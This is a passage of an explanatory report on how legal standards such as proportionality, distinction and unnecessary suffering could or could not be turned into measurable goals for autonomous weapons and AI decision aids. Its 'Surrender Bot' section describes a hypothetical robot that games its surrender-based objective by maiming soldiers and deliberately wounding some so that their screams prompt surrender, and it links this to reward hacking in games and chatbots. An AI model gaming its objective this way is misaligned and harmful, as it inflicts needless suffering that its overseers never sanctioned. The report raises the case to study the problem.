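# Objective and subjective standards in decisions delegated to AI

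## What do "objective" and "subjective" mean in law and in AI?

In everyday speech, a standard is subjective if it depends on someone's opinion and objective if it doesn't. Lawyers and AI engineers use these words differently, and the difference matters when people delegate decisions to machines. Engineers build AI systems to pursue goals expressed as numbers, whereas much of the law that governs such decisions relies on words like "reasonable" and "excessive". Lawyers and military officers have worked through this problem in most detail for the choice of targets in war, which falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict.

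Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a three-storey house. Enemy officers run a command post on the ground floor, and families live on the two floors above. Before ordering the strike, the commander has to answer two questions. How many civilians are in the building? Would the expected civilian deaths be excessive, given what destroying the command post would achieve?

The number of people upstairs is a fact. The commander may not know it, and drone footage may give only a poor estimate, but better observation brings the estimate closer to the true number. Two commanders could agree that nine civilians live upstairs, that all nine would probably die and that the enemy would need two days to restore its communications, and still disagree about whether the deaths would be excessive and so whether to go ahead. More footage would not settle their disagreement, because it is not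 about anything a camera could show.

### Three contrasts

The house example illustrates the contrast that matters most for machines. A *measurable criterion* is a test that people can settle by observation or calculation, such as a count, a distance, or a probability above a set value. An *evaluative standard*, such as "excessive", "reasonable", or "unnecessary", is one that nobody can apply without weighing or judging. The rest of this report uses these terms for the contrast because "objective" and "subjective" already have different meanings in law.

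Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, calls a legal test subjective if it depends on what a particular person intended or believed, and objective if it depends on a standard outside that person, such as what a reasonable person might have done in similar circumstances. Townley, a former legal adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, illustrates the difference with two criminal cases. Britain's House of Lords applied an objective test in *R v Caldwell* when it treated people as reckless if they created an obvious risk of damage to property, even if the risk had never crossed their minds. A South African appeal court applied a subjective test to the athlete Oscar Pistorius, who had fired through a toilet door and killed the person behind it. The judges held that the issue was whether he actually foresaw a death, and that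 what he could reasonably have foreseen did not matter.

Neither usage matches the engineer's. The test of what Pistorius foresaw is subjective, even though what he foresaw is a fact about his mind that doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. A test is objective if it depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which no one can observe.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies what is required before anyone acts ("50 km/h"), while a standard leaves whoever applies it to decide what is required ("drive carefully"). Townley uses the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy's definition, in which a rule obliges an official to respond in a fixed way to a list of easily recognisable facts, and a standard refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as fairness or due care. Most provisions fall between these extremes, so Townley prefers to call them "rule-like" or "standard-like".

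The three contrasts do not line up with one another, as a few examples show.

| Test | Can anyone measure it? | Objective or subjective in law? | Rule or standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car exceed 50 km/h? | Yes | Objective: the driver's beliefs make no difference | Rule |
| Did the driver take due care? | No, someone has to judge | Objective | Standard |
| Did the gunman foresee a death? | It is a fact, but nobody can observe it directly | Subjective | Closer to a rule |
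| Would a reasonable commander have expected excessive civilian harm? | No, someone has to judge | Objective, with a subjective element | Standard |

A speed limit and the reasonable-commander test are both objective in law, but a radar gun can check compliance only with the speed limit. Applying a seemingly plain rule can also require judgement, as with the ban on attacking civilian objects. Townley points out that a civilian object is anything that is not a military objective, and that deciding whether something is a military objective requires assessing its contribution to the fighting.

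Writers on military AI sometimes need both senses at once. In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller uses "objective" for "measurable, fact-based standards" and also for performance that lawyers would find objectively reasonable. A weapon could meet every measurable target its designers set and still not perform in a legally reasonable way.

### The treaty wording

The central provisions on targeting come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty states adopted in 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that prepared the draft, publishes the official text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977).

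Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. ("Objective" here is a noun meaning a target.) Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone who belongs neither to the armed forces nor to a few other categories of fighter. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.

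For objects, Article 52(2) sets two conditions. The object must make an "effective contribution" to the enemy's military action because of what it is, where it is, or how the enemy uses it or intends to use it. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also give the attacker "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the moment. If it is doubtful whether a house, a school or a place of worship is serving the enemy's military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. In the example, the enemy's use of the house for a command post makes it a possible military objective. Townley notes that lawyers still raise the complication of how the attacker should count the floors that the enemy does not use.

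Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, bans an attack if the incidental civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that "may be expected" from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attacker applying this rule has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, then compare them. Calculation can help with the forecast of harm, and perhaps with parts of the forecast of advantage. The comparison is harder because the drafters supplied no common unit for deaths and military advantage, and no ratio or ceiling. The words "expected" and "anticipated" also tie the test to the moment of decision, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. Townley quotes the jurist Yoram Dinstein's complaint that many people confuse "excessive" with "extensive".

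Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and refrain from any attack that they expect to cause excessive harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Although "feasible" calls for judgement, some of this is close to procedure. Townley observes that planners carry out precautions as a series of concrete steps, and that a US Joint Staff review described the article as a "checklist".

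Article 35(2) protects combatants as well as civilians. It forbids weapons, projectiles, material and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". In the late 1990s the ICRC's SIrUS project tried to make this phrase measurable by proposing medical criteria for which weapon effects qualify, because the ICRC thought earlier judgements about particular weapons had rested mostly on "subjective influences". Townley calls the effort ill-fated. Surgeons can record how severe a wound is, but deciding whether suffering is "unnecessary" also requires comparing it with the weapon's military purpose, and wound data contain no information about that.

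### The reasonable military commander

None of these articles settles whose sense of "excessive" prevails. The usual answer is the reasonable military commander's, an imagined decision-maker against whom others judge the real one. Townley attributes this figure's prominence to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court that tried crimes from the Yugoslav wars. In a 2003 judgment, its judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information the attacker had, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

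This test applies the standard of a reasonable commander, largely to the information the real commander had. A commander who sincerely thought nine deaths acceptable can still fail if no reasonable commander could have thought so. But a commander can pass even though nine people died, if he or she relied on a sound but mistaken report that the upper floors were empty. The test therefore counts as objective in law, although it has a subjective element.

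Townley sees a second source of subjectivity in the reasonable commander, who has a great deal of military and legal knowledge that most people lack, whereas lawyers usually base the reasonable person of civilian law on what most people would do. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor made the related observation that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. This seems to be a point about whose values the standard reflects. The test is still not subjective in the strict sense, because the personal values of the commander under scrutiny do not decide the matter. But it is far from a measurement, because the reasonable commander is hypothetical and a survey of serving officers would supply evidence about what is reasonable without settling it.

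### How the negotiators chose between rules and standards

Townley traces both legal debates through the drafting of Additional Protocol I and finds that the negotiators moved in different directions on different provisions. On military objectives, earlier drafts were more rule-like. The 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which never took effect, listed lawful targets. The ICRC's 1956 Draft Rules limited military objectives to things of "generally acknowledged" military importance and appended a list of categories. The ICRC explained that it did not want to leave the matter to the attacker alone, who in the tense atmosphere of war might find a military advantage in any destruction. The 1977 definition no longer required military importance to be generally acknowledged, and instead required each target to be assessed in the circumstances.

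The rule on proportionality developed in the same way. Under the 1956 draft, an attack on a town was not to cause losses beyond the "immediate surroundings" of the target, and some participants in the discussion had suggested a limit of 300 metres. Anyone with a map and a record of the damage could have checked compliance with such a limit. Sweden later tried and failed to get similar geographical wording into the Protocol. The balancing test prevailed, although some delegations protested that it was too vague. One recorded objection was that it made the protection of civilians depend on the subjective decisions of one person, the commander.

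Governments chose the evaluative standard "excessive" over a more measurable alternative. An engineer who programs the law into a machine using a fixed distance or ratio is therefore departing from the agreed text, rather than filling a gap the drafters overlooked. The governments' choice does not prove that no measure could work.

On other points the negotiators preferred rules. Several states proposed banning attackers from treating separate targets in one area as a single target if it was "reasonably possible" to attack each one separately. Other delegations objected that only the attacking forces could decide whether the targets were too close together, so the phrase would encourage area attacks. The final text bans treating several targets as one if they are "clearly separated and distinct" and lie among civilians. On reprisals, the conference also replaced an approach based on general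 principles with specific bans.

The choice between objective and subjective tests was just as uneven. Article 35(2) concerns the nature of a weapon, regardless of its user's intent, while the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" depends on what the attacker was aiming at. For attacks meant to spread terror, several delegations resisted a test of intent, and the conference settled on the "primary purpose" of the act. Townley reads this as a victory for the objective side, but that is open to some doubt because it is hard to separate the purpose of an act from that of the person who commits it.

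On his account, two groups pushed the law in opposite directions after 1977. International judges, who review attacks case by case after the event, made it more like a standard; an ICTY trial chamber's attempt to judge artillery fire by a distance of 200 metres failed on appeal. Campaigners, UN bodies and the public have been pushing for objective rules. They can see the effects of an attack within hours but seldom see the intelligence behind it, which is often decisive under the existing tests. A rule based on what people can observe from outside would let them judge an attack without that intelligence.

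Townley's own proposal is a concession to this second pressure. He suggests that states agree in advance to treat certain categories of attack as indiscriminate because of the risk they carry, whether or not the attacker was aware of it. He compares this "objective recklessness" to the *Caldwell* test, which British courts have mostly abandoned. One of his examples is dropping certain unguided munitions from above a specified altitude into a specified kind of populated area. He means this to cover the Syrian government's barrel bombs but not NATO's campaign over Kosovo. He expects political commitments at most, and does not propose a new treaty or a new test for criminal guilt.

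Townley anticipates two main objections: that fixed categories could hamper commanders in situations nobody foresaw, and that an enemy could place its military assets where attacking them would fall within a forbidden category. More generally, critics say that rules cover some acts they should not and miss others they should cover. Townley replies to the worry about missed cases that the rest of IHL would still apply. An automated system could therefore use his altitude limit to identify some unlawful attacks, but not to establish that an attack was lawful, because a bomber below the limit would still have to satisfy the proportionality rule. Townley also does not specify the altitude. Whoever sets it will have to judge how much risk to civilians is tolerable, although the people who then apply it will need only an altimeter and a map.

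### Objective functions and delegation

AI developers use "objective" as a noun meaning a goal. An *objective function* is the numerical quantity that they train or program a system to make as large or as small as possible. For example, engineers might train software to estimate from aerial images how many people are in a building, using images of buildings whose occupants someone has counted. If the software's estimate for a building is *e* and the true count is *c*, the objective function could be the average of (*e* − *c*)² over all the images. Training gradually adjusts the software's internal settings to reduce that average.

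Anyone who does this sum with the same data gets the same result, but people still had to choose the formula. Squaring the error makes one miscount of ten people weigh as much as a hundred miscounts of one. The formula also treats missing ten people who are present the same as counting ten who are absent, although the two mistakes have very different consequences for the families on the upper floors. The engineers would have no true answers to compare with on whether those families' deaths would be excessive, unless they first asked people for verdicts.

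Delegating a judgement means letting a machine's output settle a question that a person would otherwise have to settle. An autonomous weapon system involves delegation by design, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Delegation can also happen with a decision-support system, which only informs or recommends while a person formally takes the decision. If the commander accepts the software's figure of nine civilians and then does the weighing herself, she has delegated the count. If she approves the strike only because the screen shows the word "proportionate", she has delegated the weighing too, even though she formally gave the order. She could also do the weighing beforehand, by setting a ceiling of five expected civilian deaths for command posts of this kind and leaving the software to apply it. The judgement would then be her own, but she would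 have made it before she knew which house it concerned or who was living there.

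## Why would a machine need a measurable goal?

Software can apply a ceiling of five expected deaths. In 2019 Schuller, a US Marine Corps lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College's centre for international law, argued that machines can for now pursue only goals of roughly this kind, and that this limits what armed forces can lawfully use them for. Earlier critics had claimed that nobody could program international humanitarian law (IHL) into a machine at all. Schuller's claim is narrower because he thinks whether this is possible depends on the legal duty.

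### From a legal standard to a number

Schuller starts from the view that lawyers should assess a weapon by its effects much more than by the internal process behind them. He wants a weapon to meet a "rational and objective" standard somewhere between human performance and perfection, since soldiers' own performance is sometimes a low standard. Policymakers and lawyers would have to agree on the exact level, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they could.

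Not everyone accepts that starting point. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, treats compliance as relative, judging a machine against human soldiers rather than a fixed level. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, find that comparison too abstract and want to make it under the conditions of real wars. Both approaches would still need a way to score the machine's performance.

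Schuller's next premise is that "there is no such thing as subjective AI." An app that finds a user's ideal coffee shop may take account of the user's tastes, but it doesn't care about them, any more than a sewing machine values the clothes it helps to make. A system can meet human standards only because people programmed it to. If that is right, commanders can't give an AI a vague order and rely on its decency and common sense to fill in the rest, as they do all the time with human subordinates.

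Schuller holds that "for at least the foreseeable future" people will have to specify a machine's goal in numerically quantifiable terms. He cites a January 2018 interview with machine-learning experts at OpenAI. "Do not kill more than five civilians" meets this requirement if the system can tell who is a civilian, but "Do the right thing" does not. Designers could approximate the right thing with proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Schuller allows that a proxy may be good enough in some situations.

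He concludes that an AI-enabled weapon's ability to comply with IHL depends "in part" on whether people can describe its task in numbers. He sets other conditions too. For instance, he argues that the law forbids people to give a system so much combined physical capability and freedom of action that they can't reasonably predict whether its use will be lawful. He finds it unsatisfying to say that armed forces should therefore keep AI away from everything that is hard to quantify, because he thinks much of AI's military value lies in acting quickly and in ways the enemy can't predict.

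Search engines illustrate the difficulty outside war. In Schuller's simplified account, Google's search engine succeeds when the user clicks on the first result, and YouTube's succeeds when the user keeps clicking on videos. If the company told YouTube's engineers to show people what they "should" see after typing in a white-supremacist slogan, someone would have to decide what that was, and the engineers would need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. They could count later searches for the slogan, but a fall in searches would not show that racism had declined.

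### The submarine hunter

Schuller's favourable case is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines during a war between states. Its sensors pick up signals, sounds and the movements of an underwater contact. The software rules out sea life and friendly vessels as far as it can, then calculates the percentage likelihood that the contact is an enemy submarine. If the figure exceeds a cutoff that people have set, the vessel attacks. Hard rules can still block the attack, for example if the contact is in a harbour or close to an unidentified ship.

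Every step here is a measurable criterion, but much of the protection for civilians comes from where the weapon operates. Few civilians travel at the depths where military submarines operate, so a mistake is less likely to kill one. Schuller considers the objection that a person should be on board, or in contact, to override errors. He replies that both options have major drawbacks. Crews make noise, need air and supplies, and can't survive at the depths an unmanned vessel could reach, and a vessel that has to communicate is easier to hear. He accepts that such a weapon might stay in port except during a war between states.

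He makes no similar claim about fighting on land. He writes that the duty of distinction might in theory work the same way there, but that the technology of the time seemed unsuited to telling a fighter from a nearby civilian in a crowded city.

### Surrender Bot

The unfavourable case concerns the suffering of enemy soldiers. IHL bans weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. On Schuller's account, it also forbids using a lawful weapon in a way intended to cause such suffering. He concentrates on use because lawyers review a weapon's nature before deployment.

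People disagree about the use of weapons even in simple cases. When a soldier stabs an enemy with a bayonet and then twists it, the twist may look like needless pain for someone who is probably already out of the fight, but the law lets her keep attacking until the enemy is dead, has surrendered or is clearly out of action. Similarly, an artillery unit might fire high-explosive shells mixed with white phosphorus, which burns people horribly. The mixture also destroys a fuel depot very efficiently, because the explosive opens the tanks and the phosphorus lights the fuel.

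Schuller then imagines Surrender Bot, a robot that enters enemy-held buildings first. It carries a laser that can cut through body armour, and it learns, first in a laboratory and then in combat, which uses of the laser make the enemy give up. Its makers want to win with as few deaths as possible. The robot is very effective. Sometimes it kills with a shot to the forehead, usually starting with the leader if it detects one, and sometimes it cuts off a soldier's legs. It also wounds some soldiers deliberately, because their screams encourage the others to surrender. Hard rules prevent it from attacking anyone who has surrendered or is already wounded.

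Schuller asks how the designers could give this robot a standard for when suffering is unnecessary. Lawyers and programmers could try to list the forbidden acts. A treaty already forbids blinding lasers, but the list would also have to cover lasers aimed at kneecaps, genitals and every other part of the body, and the robot might still use any method left off it. He calls this a nightmare and considers two ways to avoid it.

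The designers could restrict the robot to killing instantly or waiting. Schuller rejects this because the robot would become predictable and hardly more useful than older weapons. It would also probably kill more people than a robot with more options, and if it waited too often, the enemy would destroy it. But these objections concern military value and the total number of deaths, and do not show that the restricted robot would break the law. So at least one version of Surrender Bot might comply with the rule on use, though Schuller thinks armed forces would be unwise to accept the restriction.

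Alternatively, the designers could give the robot broad discretion. It might then learn to shoot the weapons out of people's hands, which would be ideal. It might equally learn to slice small portions off many parts of a soldier's body, or to lobotomise every enemy it meets, because its training counts surrender as success and does not measure pain. Schuller cites OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points and never finished the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces such failures through to recent chatbots.

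Even with discretion, the robot would need a way to tell necessary from unnecessary suffering. Schuller thinks this would require quantifying suffering and setting limits tied to military objectives, and he says the task seems "intractable for the foreseeable future".

### Is distinction a question of fact?

The two cases lead Schuller to view each duty differently. He treats distinction as a yes-or-no question of fact, such as whether an object is an enemy submarine. The question is hard on land because the surroundings are cluttered and human behaviour is ambiguous.

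In his view, people have not agreed where to draw the line on proportionality. Most military leaders would accept that nobody may bomb an orphanage to kill one foot soldier on its roof, and that an army that refused to risk any civilian deaths would lose, but they disagree about the cases between those extremes. He does not think this disagreement rules out an objective standard. Commanders used to make the judgement and others rarely second-guessed them, so nobody had to settle where the line was.

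He says unnecessary suffering is "different in kind" and would arguably be harder to quantify than proportionality, because there is no established benchmark for weighing an enemy's suffering. The two duties seem more alike than he suggests, since both compare a harm with a military purpose and neither comparison has a common unit. The clearer difference is that people can count deaths much more easily than they can measure pain, which helps them forecast harm but not weigh it against the military purpose.

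Critics of autonomous weapons had already taken a harder line than Schuller on distinction and the other duties. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) claimed that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" and called for a ban. Schmitt replied within months in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013). Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* later extended the case to human rights law, arguing that nobody could program a robot in advance for every circumstance.

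In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012), a law professor, accepts that weapons can already recognise some military objects by their shape and dimensions, which is a matter of matching numbers. He thinks people are a different problem. In his example, soldiers are about to search a home after a tip about insurgents, in a village where people carry a ceremonial dagger, the kirpan, for religious reasons. Two boys wearing kirpans chase a ball towards the gate, and their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers don't understand. Wagner expects a human soldier to see children at play and a frightened parent, but a machine might register two armed people approaching fast and a third behaving aggressively.

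The scene shows how much a soldier may need to understand to recognise a civilian. It doesn't quite show that distinction is a matter of judgement, because the boys are civilians whatever the soldiers believe. Schuller could treat distinction as a factual question that is very hard to answer.

Wagner's argument is stronger for civilians who lose their protection by taking an active part in the fighting, and for objects with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge that carries commuters and army supplies. Before a sensor can detect "taking part", someone has to decide what counts, and the law's wording leaves room for argument. Schuller's binary description fits a submarine much better than it fits these cases.

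In practice, Wagner and Schuller are closer than this suggests. Wagner would allow a fully autonomous weapon against a remote target if its users were certain from the start that civilians were unlikely to be involved, and Schuller's submarine hunter comes close to fitting that description. But Wagner thinks such situations are so rare that the weapons would be useless for most operations, whereas Schuller thinks an undersea weapon could decide a naval war.

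### The values inside a number

When Schuller calls the output of an AI system "by definition objective", he means that it comes from a computation aimed at a level of performance that people have set. He grants that programmers' goals may reflect their own value judgements, and denies only that those judgements belong to the machine. A commander who sees the result as a figure on a screen can easily forget that people's value judgements may have shaped it.

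Whoever set the limit of five civilian deaths decided that a sixth should stop an attack, whatever the target. The limit covers deaths but not amputations. If it applies to each attack separately, ten attacks could kill fifty civilians without exceeding it. It also differs from the legal test, under which five deaths could be plainly excessive when the target is one foot soldier, and six might not be when the target is the headquarters directing an offensive.

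The submarine hunter's cutoff looks more technical, but it contains a choice of the same kind. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is an enemy submarine. Suppose that wrongly attacking something else is *k* times as bad as letting an enemy submarine go. The expected cost of attacking is then (1 − *p*) × *k*, and the expected cost of holding fire is *p* × 1. Attacking has the lower expected cost only when

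*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed enemy, the cutoff should be 90 per cent, rising to 99 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Better sonar can improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't determine *k*, because someone has to decide how much an innocent crew matters compared with the damage an escaped submarine might do.

An autonomous weapon moves the judgement about proportionality from the moment of attack to the moment of programming, so Wagner asked in 2012 whose judgement should go into the code. He describes a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and ordered the destruction of a compound with civilians inside. Insurgents had been coming and going with weapons in plain view, and the general reasoned that the civilians should therefore have known the compound had become a target. Wagner finds that reasoning debatable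 at the very least. If designers had modelled the software on the general's decisions, it would apply the same reasoning in every similar case.

The choice may also need revising during a war. Wagner notes that foreign forces in Afghanistan changed their conduct considerably after strikes that hit civilians and under pressure from the Afghan government. Software would have to follow such policy changes while staying within the law.

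### Does the goal have to be a formula?

Schuller's requirement that goals be "numerically quantifiable" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that a trained system has a numerical goal, its objective function. His conclusion needs the stronger meaning, that people can say in advance how to calculate the number from things they can measure, such as clicks or deaths. A system can meet the weaker requirement without meeting the stronger one. For example, people could look at pairs of actions and say which they prefer, and engineers could train software to predict their answers. The prediction is a number that another system can learn to maximise, even though nobody has written a formula for what makes one action better.

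Technical work on learning from human judgements is most relevant to this step of Schuller's argument. Some of it existed when he wrote, and more has followed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train AI on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it, such as a simulated robot's backflip. That comes close to "you will know it when you see it", which Schuller lists among the things we cannot tell an AI. The OpenAI post about the boat race also suggests learning from demonstrations and human feedback as ways around a badly specified reward.

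Researchers have run a similar test on "do the right thing". In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on feedback from other AI models, using a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants, although longer lists of principles still gave finer control over particular harms. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes the same one-line rule among its baselines for robots. The chatbot results show that engineers can train a system towards a broad principle without first turning it into a formula. They do not refute Schuller's doubts about Surrender Bot, because judging suffering in combat is very different from being a harmless chatbot.

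Values still enter through the choice of training examples. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model's training data to the precedents that guide a judge, since both carry patterns from the past into new cases. If examples give a phrase like "best for humanity" much of its meaning in practice, whoever selects them has some of the influence that Schuller's programmers had when they chose a number.

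This suggests a remedy for Surrender Bot that Schuller did not consider. In both of his fixes, the designers rely on hard rules or on a measure of success that leaves out pain. They could instead ask officers, doctors and lawyers to compare simulated uses of the laser and judge which caused needless suffering, then train the robot on those judgments. Nobody would have to define "unnecessary". But these are the kind of people who, according to Schuller, could argue for hours about a twisted bayonet. If half of them condemned the twist and half defended it, training would still produce a number that reflected their disagreement without resolving it.

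## How much of distinction can be measured?

Schuller treated distinction as a yes-or-no question of fact, which is close to the truth for a submarine in deep water. On land the duty covers several questions, some of which are much easier to answer with sensors than others. An attacker may need to know what kind of object is in view, what it contributes to the fighting, whether a civilian has joined the fighting, or whether a soldier has surrendered. The attacker also has to know how much doubt should rule out an attack.

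The treaty defines civilians only by exclusion, so a camera has no common feature to look for. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who thinks robots cannot apply the principle of distinction partly because the law has no definition of a civilian that programmers could translate into code. Engineers can look for signs of a fighter instead. *Targeting People* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, calls the contours, features and gestures that sensors capture "proxy indicators" for human beings. How much of distinction a machine can measure depends on how closely such proxies match the legal categories.

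### Uniforms and vehicles

Measurable features match the legal categories most closely in wars between states. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that much of distinction in such wars is object recognition, because the armies wear uniforms and often aim at each other's equipment. The attacker has to establish that something is a tank, a fighter jet or an ammunition depot. Some missiles home in on radar emissions, and some anti-tank weapons respond to the sound or ground vibration of a heavy vehicle.

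A weapon that detects tanks by sound may also attack an excavator or farm machinery. Wood accepts this but replies that users can foresee such mistakes and must account for them when deciding where to send the weapon. Engineers can measure this kind of recognition by testing the system on many vehicles and counting its errors.

Testers can measure the recognition of uniforms in the same way. Wood writes that machines can already recognize them, but the two works he cites date from 2016 and 2020, so they cannot show how current weapons perform in the field. Even a machine that recognized uniforms perfectly would make some legal errors, because medics and chaplains serve in the armed forces but the law protects them from attack. Vehicles cause a similar problem, since Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have both used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults.

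### What an object contributes

Trabucco and Heller describe a civilian truck full of building supplies, parked in an area where enemy forces are operating. To avoid attacking it unlawfully, a soldier or a machine must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, and civilian rather than military. Shape and markings may be enough to establish all three. The attacker must also recognise that the load is material for civilian construction and not, say, ammunition. A sensor might detect bags of cement, but whether the cement will go into a school or a bunker is a question of fact that depends on somebody's plans, which aren't visible on the truck.

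The treaty's definition of a military objective has two conditions, an "effective contribution" and a "definite military advantage", and more information about the truck would not settle what counts as either. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds these phrases relatively vague but the rest of the definition largely objective. Lawyers agree that "definite" excludes purely political or speculative gains, but under one expert manual the advantage can be any consequence that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's, which is a very broad standard.

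Vestner expects armed forces that use AI to give both phrases numerical values, and points to existing software that assesses how threatening an enemy aircraft is. Such software can help with the forecast. But suppose one army lorry a week crosses a bridge that commuters use every day. Sensors can count the lorries, and analysts can estimate how long a detour would delay them. Somebody still has to decide how many lorries, or how many hours of delay, would make the bridge's contribution effective.

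### When a civilian joins the fighting

Additional Protocol II, which covers civil wars, protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under the ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, an act counts as direct participation if it meets three conditions. The act must be likely to cause harm of a sufficient kind and degree (the threshold of harm), the harm must follow directly from the act (direct causation), and the act must support one side against the other (the belligerent nexus).

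According to Vestner, observers can establish harm and direct causation objectively, but the nexus to the conflict is difficult to establish because it depends heavily on the person's perceived intent. He mentions self-defence as a problem case. A shopkeeper who fires at a soldier looting his shop directly causes serious harm, but he may not be fighting for any side.

This seems too optimistic about the first two conditions. Wood lists acts that can amount to direct participation and are hard to detect: acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs. A drone's camera might show a woman on a roof making a call. Whether harm will follow depends on what she says and who is listening, and whether it follows *directly* is partly a matter of judgement.

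Suppose a man fires at a patrol on Monday and bakes bread on Tuesday. Pictures of him on Tuesday would be the same whether he is a civilian who joined in once or a member of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight for it. The civilian has regained his protection, but the group member's enemies may attack him at any time.

Engineers training a classifier, software that sorts things into categories, also need correctly labelled examples. They can ask the wearer's army to identify a uniform, but they would need lawyers to label each scene for direct participation, and lawyers disagree about the guidance. A reported accuracy of 95 per cent would then mean that the software agreed with one group of lawyers 95 per cent of the time.

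Wood suggests a way around much of this difficulty. Soldiers facing people without uniforms often have to hold their fire until somebody commits a hostile act, and a machine could do the same. It would treat everyone as a civilian until it detected them using a weapon against friendly forces or protected people. Wood acknowledges that the legal category of people who may be attacked is much broader. Trabucco and Heller favour a similar proposal from the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, under which a weapon could attack autonomously only if the target belonged to a category that is unquestionably lawful. They think this would "essentially guarantee" that the weapon never violated distinction.

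Under this remedy, the machine would not attack lookouts or bomb-layers, a limit that armed forces may or may not accept. A narrow category helps with disputes about what counts as participation, but it doesn't stop a sensor from mistaking a farm tool for a rifle. In some countries civilians carry rifles for their own protection, and a machine would have to tell whether one of them was aiming at a soldier or at a thief.

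### Surrender and wounds

The law also forbids attacks on enemy fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. They are protected only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The article applies to people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker can violate it even while sincerely believing that an enemy is still fighting.

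Wood argues that fighters who want to surrender have to signal their intention. This responds to critics who say machines would fail to recognize surrender because it seems to depend on someone's state of mind. Fighters can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag or call out. Pilots can waggle their aircraft's wings, and ships' crews can lower their flags. Anyone who waves a white flag but keeps shooting is not protected.

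These signals are conventions, which makes them much easier to measure than intentions. Wood cites reports from 2015 that South Korean sentry guns could recognise several of them, though he presents this as a claim made by others. Vestner mentions later trials. Trabucco and Heller criticise a 2021 article by Wood and Steven Umbrello for claiming that autonomous weapons could not reliably tell when a fighter had surrendered or was incapacitated. Wood has since adopted something like their view, at least on surrender.

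Wounded fighters may give no signal that they are out of the fight. A soldier who has lost a leg may still be firing, and one who lies motionless may be unconscious, dead or waiting to shoot. Vestner describes a test with more observable criteria, under which a fighter is out of the fight if he or she needs medical care and commits no hostile act. He expects that states using AI will either ignore the fighter's intentions or infer them from behaviour.

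Wood argues that what the law requires here depends on the information reasonably available to the attacker. Infantry clearing a trench can see and hear who is badly hurt, while the pilot of a fast jet usually cannot, so the law requires more of the infantry. He applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, whose sensors and distance from the fighting determine what their users can be expected to notice.

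Wood argues that an armed force would not reduce its duties by buying weapons with poor sensors, because those weapons would be lawful for fewer missions. He adds that the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An autonomous weapon therefore needs some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users limit it to something like a single strike, after which it cannot go on to kill the wounded.

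### What a detection is worth

Even a very accurate recognition system can be wrong about most of the people it flags when the people it is meant to find are rare. This problem affects the part of distinction that many think suits machines best. Winter (2020), in *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction*, wrote that machines might already surpass people at observing and recognising but fell short in judgement.

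Take an invented example. A town has 1,000 inhabitants, of whom 20 are fighters and 980 are civilians. A classifier is right about 95 per cent of each group. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, and it also flags 5 per cent of the civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it has flagged, only 19 are fighters, so the probability that a flagged person is a fighter is

19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28 per cent.

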